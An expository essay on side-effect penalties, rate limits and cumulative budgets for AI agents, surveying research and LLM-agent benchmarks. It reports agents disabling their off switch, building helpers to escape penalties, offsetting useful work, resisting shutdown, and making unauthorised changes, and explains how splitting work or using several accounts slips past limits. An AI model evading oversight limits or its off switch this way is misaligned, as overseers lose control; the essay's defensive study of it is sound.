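The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the run began. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes that other people or natural processes cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call such prevention *interference*. In their example, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.

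The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own useful work (*offsetting*). For example, an agent might earn a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

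The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline because it doesn't penalize inaction or penalize the same effect repeatedly. However, the baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact after that step. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would not have saved it, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

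### Ten units of change over ten steps

To see what splitting does, suppose a run lasts ten steps, only the agent changes anything, and it makes ten units of change. The starting state and the inaction baseline are then the same, and the stepwise baseline is the previous state. The table gives the undiscounted totals.

| Penalty | All at step 1 | One unit per step | All at step 10 | All at step 1, undone at step 10 |
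|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start, charged at every step | 100 | 55 | 10 | 90 |
| Distance from the start, charged once at the end | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Distance from the previous state, at every step | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Square of that distance, at every step | 100 | 10 | 100 | 200 |

The penalty in the first row is state-based, but its total depends on the path. Making the change at once incurs a penalty of 10 in each of ten steps, or 100 in total, while making it gradually incurs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. The total grows with both the size of the change and how long it lasts, so the agent does best to wait until the last step. If the run ended as soon as the change was complete, making it at once would incur only 10, while making it over ten steps would still incur 55. A designer therefore needs to know when the run ends to tell whether this penalty encourages splitting.

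Penalizing a side effect by its duration makes sense if the harm builds up over time, as with a service outage. It makes little sense for permanent damage, because the penalty for the same broken vase is ten times as large when it breaks early.

The penalty in the third row, like the odometer, is split-invariant but not path-independent. The penalty in the fourth row rewards splitting, as the additivity rule predicts. Only the penalty applied once at the end is path-independent.

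### What counts as distance

Real states rarely differ by a number of units, so the designer also has to choose d. One option is *unreachability*, which asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline:

d(s, b) = 1 − R(s, b).

Here R(s, b) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to go from s to b by the best route. Without discounting, R is the probability that the agent can reach b.

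Unreachability does not measure the size of irreversible damage, because breaking one vase makes the baseline just as unreachable as breaking a hundred. With the starting-state baseline, an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking the rest. With the stepwise baseline, every irreversible step adds a penalty of 1, however much damage it does. The agent receives a penalty of 10 for breaking ten vases one by one but only 1 for breaking them all in a single step, so it can reduce its penalty by merging its actions.

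*Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x and |S| is their number. In a world without chance or outside change, the undiscounted version with the stepwise baseline turns out to be path-independent. Any state that the agent can reach after a step was already reachable before it, because the agent could have taken that step first. The set of reachable states therefore never grows, the maximum never cuts off a negative term, and the charges telescope to the share of states lost between the start and the end of the run.

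This share may not match what the overseer cares about. For example, a table of ten records with no backup has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, one for each set of remaining records. Deleting one record makes the half of those states that contain it unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. The second deletion adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. The total is the same however the agent splits the deletion, but the first record accounts for about half of it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could correct this if the designer knows the right weights.

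*Attainable utility*, which Turner and co-authors proposed, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. The distance is the average of |V(b) − V(s)|, so the penalty applies to gaining abilities as well as losing them. With the stepwise baseline and no outside change, the total is split-invariant as long as no V reverses direction. An agent that gains an ability and then gives it up is penalized for both changes.

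### Effects that arrive late

*Inaction rollouts* are the usual fix for the stepwise baseline's problem with delayed effects. After each action, the designer uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. A second prediction starts from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two. The falling vase breaks only in the first prediction, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase. Turner and colleagues compared the predictions at a single future moment, while Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every future moment, giving later moments less weight.

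Rollouts still fail if the task itself requires an action with a harmful delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the vase will break. After that, the default outcome already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

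Suppose the broken vase counts as 10 units. The agent's total depends on how the penalty treats improvements.

| How the penalty treats a change for the better | Opens the door and leaves it open | Opens the door and closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (as in relative reachability) | 10 | 10 |
| Charges for it (as in attainable utility) | 10 | 20 |
| Refunds it | 10 | 0 |

Only the refund encourages the agent to close the door, and it also makes the penalty path-independent. Let H(s) be the harm that eventually occurs if the agent does nothing from state s onwards. In a world without chance, doing nothing for one more step doesn't change H, so the baseline for a step from s₀ to s₁ has eventual harm H(s₀). With refunds, the penalty for that step is H(s₁) − H(s₀). Over the whole run, these penalties telescope to H(s_T) − H(s₀), the harm the agent adds compared with never having acted. The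 stepwise penalty with refunds therefore equals a single final penalty against the inaction baseline.

Removing the penalty for a change when the agent reverses it brings offsetting back. The loop test shows that this is unavoidable, because every path-independent penalty works this way. The agent that closes the door and the agent that puts the vase back on the belt are responding to the same incentive.

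The two cases differ because opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, while saving the vase was the purpose of the task. A designer can therefore keep the refund but base the task reward on the vase being safe at the end instead of on its removal. Suppose the reward is 50 and the final penalty for deviating from the inaction baseline is 10. Putting the vase back raises the agent's total from 40 to 50 if the reward is for removing the vase, but lowers it from 40 to 0 if the reward is for the final state.

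*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes three problems with rewarding an agent for being in states where the task is complete. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore the harm that comes with those states. Some tasks have no clear point of completion and yield reward throughout. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist shutdown. Giving the reward once, at a moment the agent can't influence, avoids the third problem but not the other two. Another option is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward, but this works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress.

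### Tests in small grids

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines and distance measures on small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, with 20 repetitions for each design. A performance score, hidden from the agent, measured whether it finished the task and did so safely. The researchers scaled this score so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 was the failure the grid was built to expose.

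In the Sushi grid, the agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without removing the dish. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led it to remove the dish and score 0. The unreachability penalty did not lead it to remove the dish, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. With the other two baselines, the agent scored close to 1 under every penalty.

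In the Vase grid, the agent had 20 steps and received a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. With the inaction baseline, most penalties led the agent to offset the removal by putting the vase back. Undiscounted measures that penalise only losses did not, because the agent could reverse the removal and so incurred no penalty for it. One version of attainable utility also avoided offsetting in some runs, which the researchers attributed to incomplete learning. No penalty with the stepwise baseline produced offsetting.

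The Box grid tested whether a penalty was sensitive to the size of the damage. A box blocked the way, and the shortest route pushed it into a corner permanently. A slightly longer route left the box where the agent could still move it. Neither route allowed a return to the exact starting state, so the unreachability penalty was the same for both, and the agent took the shorter one under every baseline. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer one.

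In a fourth grid, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled it when relative reachability and attainable utility penalised only losses, but not when they penalised all differences. Penalising gains in ability can therefore be useful, though Krakovna and colleagues note that it also makes desirable changes harder.

These conditions were favourable to the penalties. For each penalty, the researchers chose the weight β that gave the best hidden score, which a real designer couldn't observe. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and they computed reachability between all pairs of states, which is impossible outside very small worlds.

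Inaction isn't always a sensible reference either. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash and spill any coffee inside, so a driving agent with the stepwise baseline receives no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a very different future. The agent then either does nothing or, if the designer lowers β, receives too small a penalty for real damage.

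### When the charge falls due

The table of ten units suggests penalizing changes in the distance D from a fixed baseline, so that the penalties telescope. With discounting, however, such a penalty is a shaping term, so it deters nothing unless the designer also adds a penalty for the final state, D(s_T), and doesn't cancel it. Without discounting, penalizing the agent as D changes is equivalent to applying the whole penalty at the end.

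A penalty applied at the end of a run works only if the run ends. If future penalties are discounted, an agent can keep the run going until the penalty is close to zero. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method includes a way to avoid this problem, although they introduced it for a different reason. They reward the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. Each future task is to reach some goal state, and its value is γ^N, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps the agent still needs to get there. The agent receives the full average value of these tasks when it reaches a terminal state and 1 − γ times that value at every other step. They interpret γ as the probability that the run continues, so 1 − γ is the probability that the current task stops at that step and another begins.

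Applied to the distance D, the same weights give a total penalty of

(1 − γ)[D(s₀) + γD(s₁) + … + γ^(T−1) D(s_(T−1))] + γ^T D(s_T).

Multiplying out and regrouping turns this into

D(s₀) + γ[D(s₁) − D(s₀)] + … + γ^T [D(s_T) − D(s_(T−1))].

The agent thus receives a penalty for each change in distance when it happens, discounted to that moment. The total penalty is the same whether the agent then stops or carries on forever, as long as the distance stays the same. With γ = 0.9, ten units of damage on the first step lead to a penalty of 9 in both cases, and this penalty is not later reversed.

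The timing of the damage still matters. Ten units of damage spread over the first ten steps incur a penalty of 5.86, instead of 9 if they all happen in the first step. But splitting also delays whatever reward the damage was for. If the agent receives a reward R once the change is complete, making the change in one step is worthwhile when 0.9R exceeds 9, or R > 10, while making it in ten steps requires 0.349R to exceed 5.86, or R > 16.8. Spreading the damage therefore doesn't help the agent unless part of the reward arrives early. The restatement of the formula in *Be Considerate* (2021) shows that with γ = 1, every step before the last has zero weight, so only the final state counts.

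An overseer of a permanent service could also apply penalties at fixed dates. Penalizing the full distance at each date would penalize the agent repeatedly for the same damage. If the overseer instead penalizes the change in distance since the last date, subtracting from the total penalty when repairs reduce the distance, the total equals the distance at the latest date. Damage that the agent causes and repairs between two dates adds no penalty. A third possibility is to penalize the long-run average of D. If the agent eventually settles in one state, the average is the distance of that state, whatever route led there. The overseer then has to average the task reward too, so this suits continuing work better than a single job.

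The 2020 paper also formally defines interference. A penalty or auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some other policy would earn more than the default policy of doing nothing. Rewarding the agent for future tasks creates this incentive, because the agent gains by stopping any outside event that would make those tasks harder. The paper's remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents then pursue each future task, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have reached the goal. In a deterministic environment, the value of each task is the smaller of the two agents' values, so the real agent can never earn more from future tasks than it would by doing nothing.

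The next table shows the average number of failures per episode in a second set of grid experiments. In the Sokoban grid, the agent had to collect two coins and could push boxes into positions where they became permanently stuck.

| Added reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
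| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This time the researchers set β to the highest value at which the agent still completed its task, a rule a real designer could follow. The results in the table come from exact calculations, which ran out of memory on a larger grid with three coins. When a small neural network estimated the values instead, the version with a baseline interfered in 5% of Sushi episodes and averaged 0.53 side effects with two coins and 1.04 with three. An agent without added reward caused three side effects in the larger grid.

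### Helpers and self-imposed limits

A stepwise penalty compares the state after the agent's action with the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing on that step. If the agent does nothing, the two states are identical and the penalty is zero. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that an agent that builds a helper and then stays idle therefore incurs at most the penalty for building it, whatever the helper does.

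Inaction rollouts narrow the gap because they predict what the helper will do while the agent is idle. In effect, they replace the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts when the helper does. Armstrong finds that the result then depends on the distance measure. Attainable utility measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an independent helper can become powerful without raising it. The penalty then prevents the auxiliary goals from being achieved, but no longer prevents a gain in power. Penalties for losing abilities work better, so Armstrong considers relative reachability less damaged than attainable utility.

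One reply is that the designer can choose auxiliary goals that any helper would affect. For example, a goal could count as achieved whenever the world differs from its state before the helper existed, so the rollout would register the helper. Armstrong answers that penalizing the helper's creation isn't enough. The penalty would have to exceed the one for doing the job in the ordinary way, and designers set β low enough to make some useful work worthwhile. A reader of Armstrong's post considered removing the baseline from attainable utility, but noted that the agent would then want to stop people nearby from becoming too capable.

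The argument is weaker against penalties that measure facts about the world. If the overseer compares the number of missing records with the inaction baseline, it doesn't matter whether the agent or its helper deleted them. A state-based count has the same advantage when a user splits work over several accounts. But the overseer must also count the helper's later effects, either by waiting for them or by predicting them.

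Armstrong's related objection is that the starting-state and inaction baselines can make an agent *dynamically inconsistent*, so that it would give up reward to limit its own future choices. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent starts seven steps from the goal. Its attainable utility is 0.9^7, or 0.48. The best route to its real task passes within three steps of the auxiliary goal, where the attainable utility is 0.73. The agent is penalized for the difference of 0.25, even though it has no intention of pursuing that goal. It would avoid this penalty if it could first make itself unable to leave its route, so it would give up some reward to remove an option it was never going to use. This resembles the upfront money pump, in which the agent also pays because of choices it never gets to make.

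One defence of these penalties is that each is a function of the state, and agents that maximise such rewards are normally consistent. The inconsistency appears only because the formal model leaves out the agent's restrictions on itself. Adding them to the state restores consistency, but the penalty then depends on whether the agent has restricted itself, which isn't what the designer meant to measure. Another defence is that some restrictions are welcome, since an agent that gains only a narrow ability is safer than one that gains a general one. A penalty on actual changes avoids the problem because unused options don't affect it, but for the same reason it doesn't stop an agent from accumulating power that it hasn't used yet.

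### Side effects of language-model agents

All these results date from 2018 to 2021 and concern agents in small simulated worlds. Recent research on language-model agents still uses a baseline but seldom tries to compute reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility by replacing the auxiliary reward functions with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of how much each overseer's score for that action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this penalty.

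Their method also adjusts λ during use, adding η(ℓ − α) after each step, where ℓ is the loss on that step, α is the target rate of losses and η sets the speed of adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss per step eventually falls to α or below, provided that the baseline action is always safe and the overseers never give another action the same score as the baseline. They tested the method on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

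| Agent | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In a separate coding test, weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's rate of harmful changes close to the target, though the agent solved fewer problems than it did without oversight.

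The guarantee covers the rate of violations per step, so it isn't split-invariant. A target of 10% allows about 10 violations in 100 steps and about 100 in 1,000. With that target, nine harmless steps lower λ by as much as one full loss raises it, so an agent that does the same work in more steps is allowed more violations. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

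*Revisable by Design* (2026) returns to reversibility, sorting an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for at some cost, and those it can't repair at all. The tools' own labels are of limited help in sorting actions this way. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive but treats these labels as advisory.

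*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead has a person describe in advance how to reverse each tool's effects. Before a call that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change and scores the sequence by its weakest step. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a partial remedy such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The program blocks the call if the score is below 0.80.

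Small losses don't accumulate, just as they don't when training uses the minimum of step scores. The program therefore allows three cancellations that score 0.9 each, even though the product of their scores would fall below the threshold. The score also has the same fault as the unreachability penalty, because it gives every irreversible action 0, regardless of size.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with the four weaker models and fell by 0.07 and 0.12 with the two stronger ones. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so we can learn more from these results about its drawbacks than its benefits.

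*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects directly on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised, and any other successful change counts as collateral damage, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one. Eleven models, all older than the current flagships, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

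Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This figure includes 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, on which the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does the job but also makes an unauthorised change. The rate was about twice as high when records were linked to each other or spread over several tools as when they were separate.

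This test checks each change against the list of authorised changes, instead of measuring the distance between the database's states before and after. Splitting an unauthorised change into smaller ones can't hide it, because each part is also unauthorised. Undoing the change doesn't remove it from the record either, so the agent gets no credit for cleaning up.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) covers cases where the agent's task is to clean up. Its scoring guide rates each repair from 1 to 5 for collateral impact, and a repair gets the top score if it breaks nothing valuable or necessary. Efficiency is scored separately, and an agent gets a lower efficiency score if it takes several steps to do what a single command could do.

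## Rate limits, spending caps and cumulative budgets

A penalty makes an action less attractive to an agent, while a limit blocks it. Limits are common in ordinary software. A payment program may reject transfers above a certain amount, and a server may stop responding to a client that sends too many requests. Limits differ mainly in how much past activity they take into account.

### Five limits and what they let through

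A *per-step cap* limits each action without keeping track of earlier ones. If the cap is 100 records, an agent can repeatedly delete 100 at a time, so the total has no upper bound.

A *fixed window* counts everything since the last reset, such as the start of the hour. With a cap of 1,000 deletions an hour, an agent can delete 1,000 records at 12:58 and another 1,000 at 13:01 without exceeding the limit for either hour. Appwrite, which makes software for developers, gives the example of a limit of 100 requests a minute that lets 200 through within a couple of seconds. It recommends fixed windows only as rough safety nets, for instance against runaway scripts.

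A *sliding window* counts back from the present moment instead. In the exact version, described in Scrimba's *Sliding window algorithms*, the program stores the time of every accepted request and, when a new one arrives, counts those from the past hour. No sixty-minute period can then exceed the limit, but the list of times may become long.

A common shortcut stores only the totals for the current and previous clock hours, and assumes the previous hour's requests were evenly spread. At 13:15, for example, it counts three quarters of the total for 12:00 to 13:00. antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns* rates its accuracy as medium. If the limit is 1,000 deletions an hour and an agent deletes 1,000 records at 12:59, the shortcut allows only 83 more by 13:05, which prevents the sudden burst. But it allows a total of 966 more by 13:58, so the agent can still delete nearly 2,000 records in under an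 hour.

A *token bucket* holds up to B tokens and gains r tokens per minute, and any that don't fit are lost. An action of size S goes ahead only if the bucket contains at least S tokens, which it then uses up. Over t minutes, the agent can use at most the B tokens that were there at the start and the r·t tokens that arrive later. Loyola University Chicago's *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, proves the resulting bound:

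total ≤ B + r·t.

If deleting a record uses one token, a bucket that holds 100 tokens and refills at 10 a minute lets an agent delete at most 100 + 600 = 700 records in an hour, whether singly or in batches. An idle agent can't save up more than 100 tokens. The bucket's capacity also acts as a per-step cap, because a request to delete 150 records at once can never pass.

A *lifetime budget* never resets or refills. Once the agent has used it up, nothing more passes until someone grants a new one.

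The table shows the most that each design allows in any period of the given length.

| Limit | Period it remembers | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per step | none | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| Fixed window, 1,000 an hour | since the hour began | 2,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 |
| Exact sliding window, 1,000 an hour | the past hour | 1,000 | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Token bucket of 100, plus 10 a minute | since the bucket was last full | 150 | 700 | 14,500 |
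| Lifetime budget of 1,000 | the whole run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Designers can also apply several limits at once. antirez gives the example of 10 requests a second, 100 a minute and 1,000 an hour. A client sending requests as fast as these limits allow reaches the per-minute limit in ten seconds and the hourly limit in just over nine minutes.

### Counting requests or counting their effects

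The window, bucket and lifetime limits are split-invariant if they count records, dollars or some other measure of size, because such a count satisfies the additivity rule. If they count requests, every request uses up the same amount of the limit regardless of its size, which favours large requests.

Amazon's virtual server service, EC2, uses both kinds of count. According to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, launching servers draws on two token buckets. One holds 1,000 tokens and loses one for each server launched, and the other holds 5 and loses one for each request. Both gain two tokens a second. A customer can launch 1,000 servers immediately with one request, or with four requests for 250 each. A customer who requests them one at a time gets five immediately and waits more than eight minutes for the rest, because the request bucket runs out. The limits are meant to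 protect the service's performance and share the service fairly, and every request adds some load, however few servers it launches.

Even a limit that counts size can treat split requests slightly differently. If a bucket contains 100 tokens, a request to delete 150 records fails completely, but if the agent asks to delete 100 and then 50, the first request succeeds. Splitting can help an agent use all of its allowance, but not exceed it.

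Separate counters let the total exceed the limit. The textbook chapter notes that N senders with identical buckets can together send N times as much as one. Ten accounts with the bucket in the table could therefore delete 7,000 records in an hour, unless the overseer can link them well enough to make them share a bucket. Similarly, if the overseer's own service runs on several servers and each keeps its own count, the effective limit is multiplied by the number of servers, so antirez recommends a shared store. The program must also check the balance and deduct from it in a single operation. Otherwise, two agents could both see the same 100 tokens and both spend them.

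### Why a rate limit doesn't bound the total

The total B + r·t has no upper limit, because the time t can keep growing. An agent with a bucket of 100 and a refill rate of 10 a minute can empty a table of 1,000 records in 90 minutes. Emptying a table of a million records would take it about 69 days.

A rate limit gives the overseer time to react. If the overseer always notices a problem and stops the agent within T minutes, the damage is at most B + r·T. With this bucket and a reaction time of 30 minutes, that is 400 records. If nobody is watching, the limit only delays the loss. At PocketOS, a bucket that counted each record would have blocked the deletion, provided the program could tell in advance how many records the call would delete.

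Rate limits suit harms that fade, such as the load on a server, which falls once the requests stop. Permanent losses accumulate, so a lifetime budget suits them better. But a lifetime budget eventually stops legitimate work too, and someone has to renew it. If a program renews the budget automatically every month, it becomes a fixed-window rate limit. A renewable budget limits the total only if the person renewing it checks what the agent has done so far and is willing to refuse.

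### Gross and net budgets

Suppose a program enforces an agent's $1,000 travel budget. The agent books a flight for $800, cancels it for a full refund, and then tries to book a train and hotel for $700. A *gross budget* counts every payment, so the total would reach $1,500 and the program would refuse the booking. A *net budget* subtracts refunds, so the total would be $700 and the program would allow it.

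Net spending is the money at the start minus the money now, so it is path-independent. Gross spending is split-invariant, but it increases with every round trip, as the number of deletions does.

The order of the steps still matters when a program enforces a net budget. If the agent tries to book the train and hotel before it cancels the flight, the program blocks it because net spending would temporarily reach $1,500. Both orders would end with $700 spent, but a program that checks every payment also limits net spending along the way.

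A net budget suits an overseer who cares only about how much money is missing at the end. A travel agent that often changes bookings would quickly exhaust a gross budget without costing its employer much. A gross budget is better if each payment has effects that a refund doesn't reverse, such as exposing card details to another seller or disrupting a supplier. Suppose the flight has a $5 booking fee that the airline keeps. Under the net budget, the agent can book and cancel it 40 times, sending $32,000 back and forth at a net cost of $200. A company that worries about turnover as well as losses can set both limits.

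The overseer must also decide what counts as a refund. If any incoming money restores the net budget, an agent could sell a company laptop worth $2,000 for $500 and gain $500 of spending power. The cash balance does not fully describe the state in this case, because it leaves out the laptop. The overseer can avoid this by restoring the budget only when a seller returns the money for a particular purchase.

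### How US law treats split cash transactions

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). If the rule applied to each transaction separately, customers could avoid it by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones. The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) therefore requires a bank to treat multiple transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of the bank's domestic branches count as one institution, and deposits made at night, at weekends or on holidays count towards the next business day.

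In the terms used above, this rule is a fixed window with a gross count. It totals cash in and cash out separately. If a customer deposits $6,000 twice and withdraws $12,000 on the same day, both totals exceed the threshold even though the account balance hasn't changed. The rule also has the usual weakness of a fixed window. It doesn't add amounts across the boundary between days, so deposits of $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday don't trigger a report.

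Congress addressed this gap by banning deliberate evasion instead of extending the window. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report, with a maximum prison sentence of five years. The maximum rises to ten years if the person breaks another US law at the same time, or if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* repeats the ban in the regulations.

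The legal definition of structuring, quoted in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, has no minimum amount or time limit and covers transactions at several banks or by several people acting together. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) confirms that a bank need not add up deposits made on different days when deciding whether to file a currency report, but the deposits are still structuring if the customer's purpose was to avoid that report. The bank must file a separate suspicious activity report if it has reason to suspect structuring and the transactions total at least $5,000.

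The amounts deposited rarely establish intent on their own. The manual warns examiners not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. The bank should look at the account's history and other information about the customer, since a shop may take in that much cash. The law thus combines a mechanical count, which takes little effort but is easy to stay under, with a judgement about intent, which requires investigation but can't be avoided by keeping below a set amount.

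A purpose test is harder to apply to AI agents, which may split their work without intending to evade a limit. The overseer may still want to prevent the combined result. A cumulative count works regardless of why the agent split the work.

Low thresholds also produce many reports that law enforcement never accesses. According to a letter from members of Congress, summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), there were about 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025. The letter cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of currency transaction reports. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1970. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director said Treasury officials may take steps to raise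 it. A higher threshold would reduce the number of reports on ordinary business but also allow larger transactions to go unreported.

### Adding up small disclosures

Information can also leak in small amounts. An analyst who runs enough queries on a medical database may learn about individual patients, even if each answer is only a statistic. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that limits such leaks, and researchers have worked out in detail how the risk accumulates.

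The guarantee compares two databases, x and x′, that differ in one person's record. A program M that answers questions using some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. For a question such as how many patients have diabetes, the program can meet this limit by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to the count. A slightly weaker guarantee adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows a small probability that the privacy loss is much larger than ε.

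Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions with ε = 0.1 each. The simplest rule adds up the values, for a total of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, this total guarantees very little. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, also state the "advanced" rule for k questions, which allows an additional failure probability δ′:

total = k·ε·(e^ε − 1) + ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)).

With δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 4.80, so the total is about 5.9. This is lower than the total from simple addition because the noise makes some answers reveal more than average and others less, and these deviations partly cancel. Their combined size grows with the square root of k. Later formulas reduce the first term by about half. Those in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) and *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*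 (2022) both give about 5.3 for this example. For up to 28 questions at this ε and δ′, however, simple addition gives a lower total than the advanced rule.

Under the advanced rule, a hundred questions with ε = 0.1 use only 5.9 of the privacy budget, while one question with ε = 10 uses 10. The split questions use less because the analyst learns less from them. If all hundred ask for the same count, averaging the answers leaves a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 0.14 for the single question. A squared penalty also falls when an agent deletes records in smaller batches, but the same records are deleted either way.

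The advanced rule also requires the number of questions and the ε of each to be fixed in advance, although the analyst can choose the questions along the way. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking until an answer exceeds some threshold. Nobody knows beforehand how many questions that will take, and putting the final number into the advanced formula doesn't necessarily give a valid bound. Adding up the ε values still gives a valid bound.

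They offer two tools for analysts who decide as they go. A *privacy filter* has a fixed budget and cuts off access before the loss exceeds it, except with a small probability. It matches the advanced rule up to a constant factor. A *privacy odometer* has no budget and reports an upper bound on the loss so far. That bound must hold after every question, because the analyst may stop at any point, and they prove that this requirement sometimes forces the bound to be looser. Ignoring constants, their odometer's bound is worse than the advanced rule by a factor of at most √(log log n) for a database of n records, or about 1.7 for a billion records.

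Both tools work only if the accountant counts every answer that anyone receives from the database. If two analysts each use a budget of 10 and then pool their answers, the total under simple addition is 20. All analysts must therefore share one budget for the data. The budget must also be gross, with no use ever credited back, because an analyst can't unlearn an answer.

### Spending limits for AI agents

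Payment companies now offer cards for AI agents with limits that range from a single transaction to a recurring budget, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). A single-use card has a lifetime budget of one purchase. A recurring budget is a fixed-window limit, so an agent with $500 a month can spend $1,000 around the turn of the month unless the issuer adds a second limit.

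An agent can also stay within its spending limit and still exceed its authority. In PYMNTS's example, a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and the agent finds a cheaper offer from a different seller. The purchase costs less than the approved amount, but the company didn't approve that seller. Companies often base identity checks on payment size too. In one study that PYMNTS cites, 61% of firms used real-time identity signals only for high-value or high-risk payments. If a firm judges value one payment at a time, an agent could avoid the high-value check by splitting a large payment into smaller ones, as it could with a per-step cap.

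A user can authorize an agent for one task or session, which is broader than approving a single purchase but narrower than setting a recurring budget. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) proposes recording this authorization in a form that the user approves and the agent's provider digitally signs. If an agent should find a shirt but not buy it, the record might allow 15 minutes of searching and forbid purchases and transfers of purchasing power to another agent. Every company involved would store the same short-lived task reference, and the retailer would check the signed record before accepting an order.

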